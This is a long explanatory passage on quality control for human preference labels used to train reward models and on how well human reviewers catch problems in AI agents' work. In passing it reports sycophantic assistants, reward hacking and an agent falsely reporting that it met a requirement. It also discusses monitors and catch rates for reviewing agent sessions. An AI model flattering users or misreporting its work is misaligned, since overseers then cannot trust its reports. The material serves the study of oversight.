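| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues warn that these rates hold only where the other annotators already agree. The 100% figures result from how Nvidia filtered the data. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Nvidia kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart. Scores on opposite sides can therefore survive only if they are −1 and 1. If the other two annotators agree on the better response with an average strength above 1, a third score on the opposite side would have removed the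 pair.

The counts fit this explanation exactly. The table has 7,165 judgements from 2,467 pairs, as expected if each pair had three annotators and 118 pairs had a split vote. All 118 disagreements are in the first row. Annotators disagreed about which response is better in only about 5% of these pairs, compared with 24% and 39% in the unfiltered data that *Diverging Preferences* examined. The analysis therefore can't show whether strong preferences predict agreement among annotators before filtering.

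Repeated comparisons are a better test because no such filter applies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked again after three days repeated 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 75 comparisons it could be chance.

Annotators at different vendors may also use the scale differently. Wang and colleagues report that annotators at Scale AI gave mostly clear preferences, whereas those at Translated, who handled the multilingual work, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer who kept only the strong preferences from both vendors could discard mostly multilingual data.

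### Choosing a check for each attribute

A manager can choose a method for each attribute by asking up to three questions about it, instead of looking for one method that suits the whole task.

The first question is whether a reference answer exists. It might come from a fact, a test, the user's instruction or the developer's policy. If experts working separately keep giving different answers and no policy settles the matter, there is no reference answer, and a panel's majority vote shouldn't be used as one.

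If there is no reference, the manager should check whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. If only a few people change their answers, the problem is probably with those people. If most do, the question is probably bad, or nobody has a preference, and replacing the annotators won't help. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator and offering an "unsure" option so that people don't have to invent a view.

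If the answers are stable, the last question is whether groups of annotators differ. Reliably detecting a difference between 60% and 40% takes about 95 people in each group, so small teams can detect only very large differences.

| What the manager finds | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| A reference answer exists | Known-answer items, calibration against the reference, audits for critical errors |
| No reference, and a few annotators are unstable | Review those annotators, and check whether removing them changes the result |
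| No reference, and most annotators are unstable | Reword the question, split it or drop it |
| Stable answers, and groups agree | Several independent labels per pair, with repeated items to track drift |
| Stable answers, but groups differ | Narrower questions to test for different readings; if the difference remains, record each group's share and don't calibrate it away |

In an invented item based on the grieving user, the user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss. Please answer in three sentences and name a charity that can help." Response A offers religious comfort in three sentences and names a suitable charity. Response B is secular, takes five sentences and names a charity that closed last year.

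Response B fails on length and on the charity, and both have reference answers. An auditor can count the sentences and look up the charity, so an annotator who misses either problem has made a mistake.

There is no reference answer for which of two responses, A or B, is more comforting. Suppose a manager asks 100 religious and 100 non-religious annotators, then asks them again two weeks later. 85% give the same answer both times, so most of them have a stable view. Among the religious annotators, 75% choose A, compared with 30% of the non-religious annotators.

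Before treating this as a difference in taste, the manager should find out what people thought the question meant. Some may have chosen what would comfort them, and others what would comfort a stranger, so the manager asks the two questions separately. Suppose the groups still differ on what would comfort them, but 80% of each group choose B for a user whose beliefs they don't know. The developer could then use the answers about a stranger to train the model's default behaviour, and the answers people gave for themselves to train its behaviour with users who have mentioned their faith.

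A single overall label would lose all of this. If a response with a critical error can't beat one without, A wins because B gets the charity wrong, but a reward model trained only on the label might learn that mourners want religion. The developer can avoid this by correcting the charity and the length in B before asking anyone which response is more comforting.

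## What label errors do to the trained model

A reward model learns from many thousands of labels, so one misleading label about a grieving user does little harm. If errors are random, the other labels will outweigh it, but they won't if most annotators make the same mistake. How much a developer gains from better QA therefore depends heavily on which kind of error it removes.

### Random flips

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer the first of two responses, and careless clicks reverse a share $e$ of the labels. A label can then favour the first response in two ways. Either the annotator preferred it and the label is intact, or the annotator preferred the other response and a slip reversed the label. Adding the two chances gives the observed preference:

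$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If 80% of people prefer the first response and 15% of labels are reversed, 71% of the labels will favour the first response. The table shows how reversing 15% of labels changes the score gap that a reward model learns under the Bradley–Terry formula.

| True preference | True score gap | Observed preference | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 57% | 0.28 |
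| 80% | 1.39 | 71% | 0.90 |
| 98% | 3.89 | 84% | 1.63 |

The better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed, but large gaps in score shrink more than small ones. If 15% are reversed, no response can win more than 85% of its comparisons, so the learned gap can't exceed about 1.7, however bad the losing response is. Random errors therefore shrink the difference in score between a serious fault and a minor one.

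Label errors also make each label less informative. At an error rate of $e$, flipped labels shrink the observed preference's distance from 50% by a factor of $1-2e$, and the number of labels needed to detect the preference grows in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$. For close pairs, a label therefore carries about $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as an error-free one, which is 0.81 at an error rate of 5%, 0.49 at 15% and 0.04 at 40%.

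Cai and Li describe inattentive users with an equivalent formula. An annotator who labels 30% of pairs by coin toss does the same damage as one who reverses 15% of labels, because half of the tosses give the correct label.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the error rate vary from pair to pair, which is more realistic and more worrying. Suppose annotators reverse 5% of labels on ordinary pairs, but 60% on pairs where the worse response is fluent but gives the wrong dose. If 90% of people would prefer the correct answer after checking it, only 42% of the labels on those pairs will favour it, and the reward model will learn to score the wrong answer higher. If such pairs make up 5% of the data, the overall error rate is only about 8%.

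### Biases that annotators share

A preference for long or confident answers is a more ordinary example of an error that many annotators share. If two responses are equally good but annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of this bias.

Training can then amplify it. Developers usually train a model to earn high scores while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. If this training fully succeeds, the odds that the model gives response 1 instead of response 2 become

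$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The 60% preference gives the longer response an advantage of 0.41 points. A model that used to give long and short answers equally often will give the long one 69% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5, and 98% of the time if it is 0.1. Real training usually stops short of this, but it moves in the same direction.

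Random errors shrink the gaps between scores. A developer can partly compensate by lowering $\beta$, so that the model follows the scores more closely, but this also amplifies every shared bias.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose own hypothesis concerns annotators under strain, cite evidence of such a bias in real preference data. Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to win in existing human comparisons, and that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, meaning they tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite experiments in which too much training on an imperfect reward model lowered the true quality of the answers. Methods that train directly on the preference pairs had a similar problem.

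### Experiments with reversed labels

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is an early systematic test. It used a small language model with 770 million parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The researchers treated a much larger reward model's choice of the better response as the correct label, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels. They trained the small model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and measured its win rate, or how often its answer beat the original model's.

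When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The square rule predicts roughly this pattern. Going from 10% to 20% errors removes 44% of a label's value, while going from 35% to 45% removes 89%. Training still helped at a 45% error rate and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

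Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of label error and found that they did similar harm. In one, every label was equally likely to be wrong, and in the other two, labels were wrong more often when the two answers were close in quality. But none of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, so the result is weak evidence about the harm done when labellers share a preference for longer answers.

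Xu and colleagues made the errors depend on features of the content, such as response length. The table shows their results for plain DPO on a model with a billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly.

| Labels reversed | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
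| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 30% | 55% | 65% | 73% | 21% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On HH_Golden, reversing one label in ten made the model worse than it was before this training. Its accuracy barely fell, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the damage. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the large difference in style between the data set's good and bad responses, which plain DPO tends to overfit.

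The UltraFeedback results are less consistent. The win rate rose as label errors increased from 20% to 30%, while accuracy kept falling, so the AI judge that decided the wins was probably responding to something other than the quality the labels recorded. The top row also used a larger training set than the others, which makes the first drop hard to interpret.

Xu and colleagues' own method estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and adjusts the training to match. With this method, the win rate on HH_Golden was 89% when 10% of the labels were wrong and still 79% when 40% were. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback with 40% errors, it raised the win rate from 56% to about 69%. The test favoured the method because the same type of formula generated the errors and estimated them. Real annotators' mistakes may not be predictable by any formula based on length.

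Label errors have milder effects when the reward model is separate. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reversed labels in three data sets and tested a method that ignores labels inconsistent with those of similar responses. On the safety data set PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the reward model's squared error by 36% compared with ordinary training. They then used the reward models to train two chat models. On a standard test of harmful requests, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 for one and from 0.953 to 0.965 for the other. The gains on two other tests were also mostly small.

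A large improvement in the reward model therefore made only a modest difference to behaviour. But the comparison was between ways of handling the same flawed labels, so it doesn't show what effect clean labels would have had.

These experiments disagree partly because they study different errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes reversing a random share of pairs as the standard procedure. Random reversals are convenient, but they are the least harmful kind of error because they don't push the model in any particular direction. A developer whose annotators tend to make the same errors should expect worse results than experiments with random reversals suggest.

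The training method also matters. Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same comparisons in different ways. With plain DPO, the model beat a stronger model 16.4% of the time on a chat benchmark, after a correction for response length. With a version that used the strength of annotators' preferences, allowed for uncertain prompts and corrected for length during training, it won 21.6% of the time. Changing the training formula can matter about as much as a moderate change in the error rate, and it may be cheaper.

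### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Developers can also try to clean finished data, but first they have to know which labels are wrong. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset differ widely. Song and colleagues' AI auditor flagged 14.9% of a random sample. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of labels that conflicted with its reward model. Pan and colleagues used software that flagged 39% as implausible. None of these figures is a true error rate, because a flagged label may be a mistake but may also reflect an unusual taste or a pair that is hard to predict.

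*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods by training models on the cleaned data. The most reliable method removed a pair if most of six reward models disagreed with its label. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave to Llama3-8B's answers after DPO. The last column shows the result of keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts, without checking their labels.

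| Data set | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed | Prompts selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.72 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 7.03 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 6.52 |

Removing suspect pairs helped on all four data sets, while reversing their labels did harm on three. When Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs in HelpSteer2, they found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which reversing the label can't fix. The last column supports this explanation, since choosing better prompts alone produced a good part of the gain on two data sets. So not all of the benefit of cleaning comes from removing annotators' mistakes.

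The evidence is somewhat circular, because reward models selected the data and another reward model scored the outcome. Yeh and Li found that human judgements agreed well with their other measure, an AI judge, but they checked only 50 comparisons. Voting by a committee of reward models may also suppress minority preferences, just as removing annotators who seem inconsistent may.

In *RLTHF*, reversing labels improved DPO on both data sets, which appears to contradict these results. But one was HH-RLHF, the only data set where reversal by committee also helped in Yeh and Li's experiments. The benefit of reversal depends on what share of the suspect labels are wrong. If 60% are wrong, reversing them all leaves 40% wrong, and by the square rule each reversed label is worth about 4% of a perfect label. If 92% are wrong, each is worth about 71%.

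*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that cleaned 40 million public preference pairs. When two older reward models together chose which labels to reverse, people agreed with 60% of the reversals. When the project used new reward models based on carefully checked human labels, people agreed with 92%. Adding reversed pairs from the second process raised the final reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

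### More labels or better ones

The square rule also gives a break-even price for quality. Labels with a 5% random error rate are worth 0.81 of a perfect label and those with a 15% rate are worth 0.49, so the better ones are worth about 65% more. If labels with a 15% error rate cost $0.30 each, a developer should be willing to pay up to about $0.50 for one with a 5% rate. Above that price, it should buy more of the $0.30 labels instead. Shared errors have no break-even price, because additional labels can't make up for them.

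The same reasoning applies to having several people label each pair. Suppose annotators make independent errors on 15% of pairs that have a right answer. A majority vote of three is wrong on 6% of those pairs and is worth 0.77 of a perfect label. Three labels on three different pairs are worth 1.47 perfect labels in total. It is therefore better to spend the money on new pairs, unless preparing a pair costs more than about two and a half times as much as labelling it once. If annotators are wrong 30% of the time, voting becomes worthwhile once preparing a pair costs about as much as labelling it once.

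This calculation leaves out other uses of repeated labels, such as measuring agreement. It also assumes that training uses noisy labels efficiently, but Pan and colleagues argue that ordinary reward models tend to memorise errors. If they are right, label accuracy is worth more than the rule implies.

Researchers have also studied which comparisons to collect on a fixed budget. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tested ways of choosing which pairs to compare when ranking 100 items. A method that picks informative pairs did best at most budgets, and the usual Bradley–Terry approach overtook it only after more than 17,500 comparisons. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found it best to label pairs with close predicted scores and to spend more of the budget in the early rounds of training.

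The advice about close pairs may not suit human annotators. That study used a simulated labeller and assumed that every pair cost the same, but people find close pairs harder. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows in theory that label accuracy depends on both the annotator's ability and how much the responses differ. In its model, a fivefold increase in the variance of response quality raises the share of correct labels from 73% to 84%. Better annotators could also reach 84% on the original responses. A developer who chooses close pairs therefore needs more careful annotators, and should test them on such pairs before committing the budget.

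Another option is to put more effort into each comparison. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) recommends picking the best of a larger group of responses when human labels are scarce, and collecting more pairs from smaller groups when AI judges make labels cheap. Finding the best of eight responses in a knockout takes seven comparisons, but the paper gives the figure as three, which is the number of rounds. The extra human effort is therefore greater than the paper implies.

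Liu and colleagues offer the most practical evidence that volume can't make up for poor quality. Adding 12 million uncleaned pairs to their starting data barely changed the reward model's score. An eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. If the errors in the uncleaned data had been purely random, 12 million more pairs should have helped considerably. Many of those pairs came from AI systems, so shared errors are a plausible explanation, though much of the data may also have been repetitive or irrelevant.

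The budgeting advice is less reliable. In one example, a developer with $50,000 spends half on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each. The other $25,000 is supposed to pay for 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and several million cheaper automatic checks, but the AI labels alone would use all of it.

### Human labels in 2026 training

Much of the feedback in current training comes from programs and AI judges rather than from people comparing two answers. Programs can check mathematical answers and run tests on code, while AI judges label pairs or apply rubrics written by experts. The formula for random flips still holds for any pairwise labels, but the sizes of the effects in these experiments may not carry over. Most of the chat models had between 770 million and eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

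Automation also makes errors more systematic. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison on a chat benchmark in which crowd workers' labels were wrong 19 to 37% of the time and AI judges' labels 15 to 34%. The rates are similar, but a single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair, whereas biases vary among thousands of crowd workers. A bad line in a rubric affects every response that the AI judge grades with it, not just one comparison as an annotator's slip does. A faulty test will reject the same correct solution every time. Checking rubrics and tests before use should therefore be worth much more per item than checking individual labels.

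In Liu and colleagues' project, at least, people still supplied the standard that the AI judges imitated. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking, out of 26 million in the final training set. In a smaller experiment, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had labelled raised the score by 0.9 points compared with using the judges alone.

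Each human label now has more influence than it used to. In this project, there are at least 50 other pairs for each one that people checked, and any bias in the human labels can spread to all of them. The annotators prioritized uncontroversial pairs with objective answers and discarded those they couldn't decide. That makes the labels more reliable, but we can learn little about tastes from the results.

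### From the labelling floor to the trained model

Liu and colleagues come close to testing whether a specific change in QA improves the final product, which a contact-centre manager would want to know. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different rules, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set, starting from one that scored 71.0 on average.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
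|---|---|
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes from an AI model on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also a full checking procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 may be due to chance. The full procedure's gain of 3.2 points is too large to be explained that way. The procedure required annotators to look up facts and have code run before judging it, much as a good auditor checks a refund against the policy instead of trusting the worker's tone. But it changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

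It also tested only the reward model. Liu and colleagues trained chat models with their reward models, and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when they used an older reward model. But the old and new reward models differ in much more than how annotators worked. A much better reward model also may not make a chat model much better. Pan and colleagues' much better reward model made the chat models only slightly safer.

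None of these experiments tests how a change in the QA of annotators' work affects the trained model's behaviour. A direct test would randomly assign annotators to the old or the new checks, have both groups label the same prompts at equal total cost, and train several models on each set of labels, because two training runs on identical data can differ by chance. People who don't know which labels produced which model would then compare the models' answers. They would count critical errors separately, because an average score could easily hide a change in rare errors such as wrong doses.

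## How much human reviewers of AI catch

Careful labelling may make an AI agent less likely to misbehave, but people still have to notice when it does. Like factory inspectors and airport screeners, they have to find the few bad items among many good ones. Much of the useful evidence comes from research on inspectors, which began in the early 20th century, because researchers have studied reviewers of AI agents for only a few years.

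### Catch rates and false alarms

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real problems they flag, and their false-alarm rate is the share of good items they flag. Measuring these rates requires a reference answer for every item, including the ones the reviewer approved, because any problems they missed are among those.

Whoever supplies the reference answers has to work independently. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared the judgement of one of its authors with labels that software had given to records of AI agents' work. The author could see the software's labels and, on 67 of the 90 records, confirmed them all in one step. The two agreed on whether the agent's final answer was correct in all 67 cases compared, but every case came from those one-step confirmations. The paper acknowledges that this favours agreement, so the perfect score is very weak evidence of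 how many errors either would have found alone.

A low catch rate can have two causes. The reviewer may be unable to tell good work from bad, or may be able to tell but need a lot of evidence before flagging anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item makes the reviewer more or less suspicious and that they flag whatever exceeds some threshold. With $H$ for the catch rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, the ability to tell good from bad ($d'$) and the reluctance to flag ($c$) are

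$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A reviewer who guesses has a $d'$ of 0.

Suppose an AI agent completes 100,000 sessions and 100 of them contain a serious problem. The table compares four imaginary reviewers who each look at every session.

| Reviewer | Problems caught | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy |
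|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | none | none | 99.9% |
| Reluctant to flag | 65 | 1,698 | 2.5 | 0.87 | 98.3% |
| Quick to flag | 90 | 10,989 | 2.5 | −0.03 | 89.0% |
| Better judge | 90 | 1,998 | 3.3 | 0.39 | 98.0% |

The reviewer who approves everything has the highest accuracy but catches no bad sessions. The reviewer who is reluctant to flag and the one who is quick to flag are equally good at telling good sessions from bad, but their accuracy differs by nine percentage points. Even the reviewer who is better at telling them apart has lower accuracy than the reluctant one. A manager who rewarded accuracy would therefore give reviewers a reason to stop flagging sessions.

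Some reluctance to flag problems is reasonable. If a false alarm wastes 10 minutes and a missed problem takes 1,000 minutes to fix, a reviewer should flag anything with more than about a 1% chance of being bad. If a miss wastes only as much time as a false alarm, they should flag only what is more likely bad than good. Managers therefore have to tell reviewers how serious a miss is, or each reviewer will choose their own threshold.

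In practice, an automated monitor usually checks sessions first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) estimates that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside these companies. Suppose a monitor catches 80 of the 100 problems and wrongly flags 1% of the good sessions. It would send reviewers about 1,080 sessions, and 7% of them would contain a problem. Problems would be much more common in these sessions than in the full set, but still rare enough to affect how people search. The reluctant reviewer would catch 65% of the 80, so the whole system would catch 52 of the 100 problems.

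### Inspectors and rare targets

Factory inspectors miss many defects. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that error rates of 20 to 30% are typical and that misses are much more common than false alarms. The figure comes from a 1975 publication, but rates in some current work are no better. Inspectors who look for fine cracks with a penetrating dye detect only about half of them. For very simple accept-or-reject tasks, the error rate can be as low as one in 1,000.

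Good inspectors are hard to identify when hiring. Ann Speed, one of See's co-authors, led studies of more than 1,000 airport screeners at ten US airports. Some screeners were much better than others, but tests of eyesight, intelligence and spatial reasoning, even combined, explained no more than 4% of the variation in their accuracy. An AI company would probably do better to measure reviewers' accuracy on the job than to look for a good entrance exam.

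Attention also declines during a session. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing more jumps within the first half hour. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection. They also warn that automation can make the problem worse, because an inspector who used to search actively now only watches a machine do it.

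People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In the usual experiment, they search pictures for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a gun in an X-ray of a bag. When targets become rare, the share missed can rise from 10% to 30 or 40%, although the pictures are no harder. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches for targets that appeared in roughly half of the pictures with searches for targets that appeared in 1 to 30%.

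When targets were rare, people's willingness to flag items fell by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect. Their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed (0.13, which could be chance). People searching for rare targets therefore behave like the reluctant reviewer in the table, who catches fewer problems and raises fewer false alarms.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also failed to get usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Most of the experiments used rates of 2 to 5%, and few went below 1%, where the most serious AI failures probably are.

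Early laboratory studies with radiologists had conflicting results on whether the rarity of abnormalities changes what radiologists can detect or only their threshold for reporting it. An earlier meta-analysis found that the effect of rarity depended on the type of picture, but Caruso and colleagues did not find this in their larger collection of studies. Experience doesn't seem to protect people, since the effect was about as large for professionals as for novices.

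Feedback matters more, as the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people were told after every picture whether they were right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find. For road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and counted borderline cases as part of the rare category. Reviewers of AI agents seldom learn whether an approval was right, so they may be less reluctant to report a problem than people in the laboratory, in which case the experiments exaggerate this danger.

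Reviewers may also miss rare problems because their attention wanders. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of pictures, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Making reviewers more willing to flag problems would not help them catch problems they never saw.

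A reviewer may even sensibly decide to check less as the AI improves. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer of AI drafts who wants to minimize the total time spent on mistakes and on checking for them. Suppose a mistake takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 minutes to fix, and 10 hours to deal with if it gets through. If 10% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes, and 0.85% of drafts will go out with a mistake. If the AI improves so that only 2% of drafts contain a mistake, the reviewer should check each for about 4 minutes, and 0.85% will still go out with one. In this model, improving the AI at first saves time but doesn't reduce mistakes in the final work.

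The danger comes from overestimating the improvement. A reviewer who believes that 1% of drafts contain a mistake when the true figure is 10% will check for less than a minute and let 8.5% through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short reports with company filings. When he told it that mistakes were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report than when it was given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none. The experiment did not test people, but people who have seen an agent succeed fifty times in a row could easily make the same mistake.

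### Two studies of people checking agents

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that passed the checks but broke one requirement. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

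Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, but they found and fixed only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not use confidence ratings to choose which reviews to repeat.

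Few of the misses were due to laziness. The table shows what happened with all 71 silent defects.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and overlooked it | 5 |
| Noticed the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
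| Found and fixed it | 28 |

In one task, for example, the code had to add up a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not have revealed this. A reviewer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the full charge as the balance instead of zero. Nearly all the reviewers did some checking, which a log of their activity would have shown, but the most common failure was using a check that could not have found the problem.

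The catch rate also varied by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often participants used AI agents made no measurable difference.

An obvious failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, it would usually wear off before the next failure for reviewers of a reliable agent, who see long runs of good work between failures.

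In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make reviewing easier with a better display. They worked with an agent that uses a web browser to answer practical questions, such as how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In their first study, 10 of 12 completed attempts at the aquarium question produced a wrong answer. Most often the agent had failed to find the youth price and guessed it, and only half of the people who were given an answer based on a guessed price noticed.

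In a second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

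The final study tested a display that combined the list of requirements with the full record of the agent's work. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, which works out to only two more correct judgements out of 48.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
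| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate did not change, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. The display may have encouraged that confidence because it repeated the agent's account of its work, showing a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

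Both studies are small, and their participants were not professional reviewers. The participants caught roughly half or fewer of the less obvious errors, even though at least half of the agent's work was wrong. Professional reviewers may know their subject better, but the work they check contains far fewer errors, and the research on inspectors suggests that this would lower their catch rate.

### Planted flaws

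A company can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting flaws in the sessions they review. With 80 planted flaws, it can measure a catch rate of 70% to within about 10 percentage points. If it relied on real problems instead, and one session in 1,000 had one, a reviewer would have to see 80,000 sessions to come across about 80, and someone else would have to find every one the reviewer missed. Planting flaws is the same method as using known-answer items in labelling, except that the planted items are nearly always bad ones.

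Airports test their baggage screeners every day with Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it. If the screener spots the threat, the system immediately shows that it was fictitious. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

In a related practice, an outside organisation tests a clinical laboratory by sending it a sample whose contents the organisation already knows. Staff who know it is a test may run the sample twice or give it to their best technician, so the result reflects the laboratory's best work. To check routine work, including mistakes in handling and reporting, the organisation can send the sample through an ordinary clinic under an invented patient's name.

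A fictitious gun tests one person's search of one image, while an undisclosed blood sample tests every step from the clinic to the final report. An AI company can run either kind of test. Adding flawed sessions to those the monitor has already flagged measures the reviewer's catch rate (65% in the earlier example), while adding them before the monitor runs measures the catch rate of the whole system (52%).

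Planting flaws may also make reviewers better, which few other remedies do. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that did not reliably work. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not looked at didn't help them find rare targets, and neither did splitting the picture in two. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not remove the effect of rarity, and experiments with two people searching the same picture gave conflicting results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, of which only one worked. That one interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were frequent and people received feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

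Becker and colleagues scattered the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, students searched 250 pictures for a T among Ls, and 10% of the pictures contained one. Adding 50 pictures with a T, each followed by feedback, raised the catch rate on the original pictures. In a later experiment with 81 students and two possible targets, the catch rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%, but a T is easy to recognise once found, so planted flaws could still cause false alarms in harder work.

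The benefit was limited to the kind of target planted. When all of the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at shapes resembling the targets they had seen most often, which may explain the difference. If a company planted only deleted files in its agents' sessions, its reviewers might get better at spotting deleted files but no better at spotting a falsified test result. It should plant many kinds of flaw and report a catch rate for each. Catch rates in the programming study ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the flaw, so a single average would depend mostly on which flaws the company chose.

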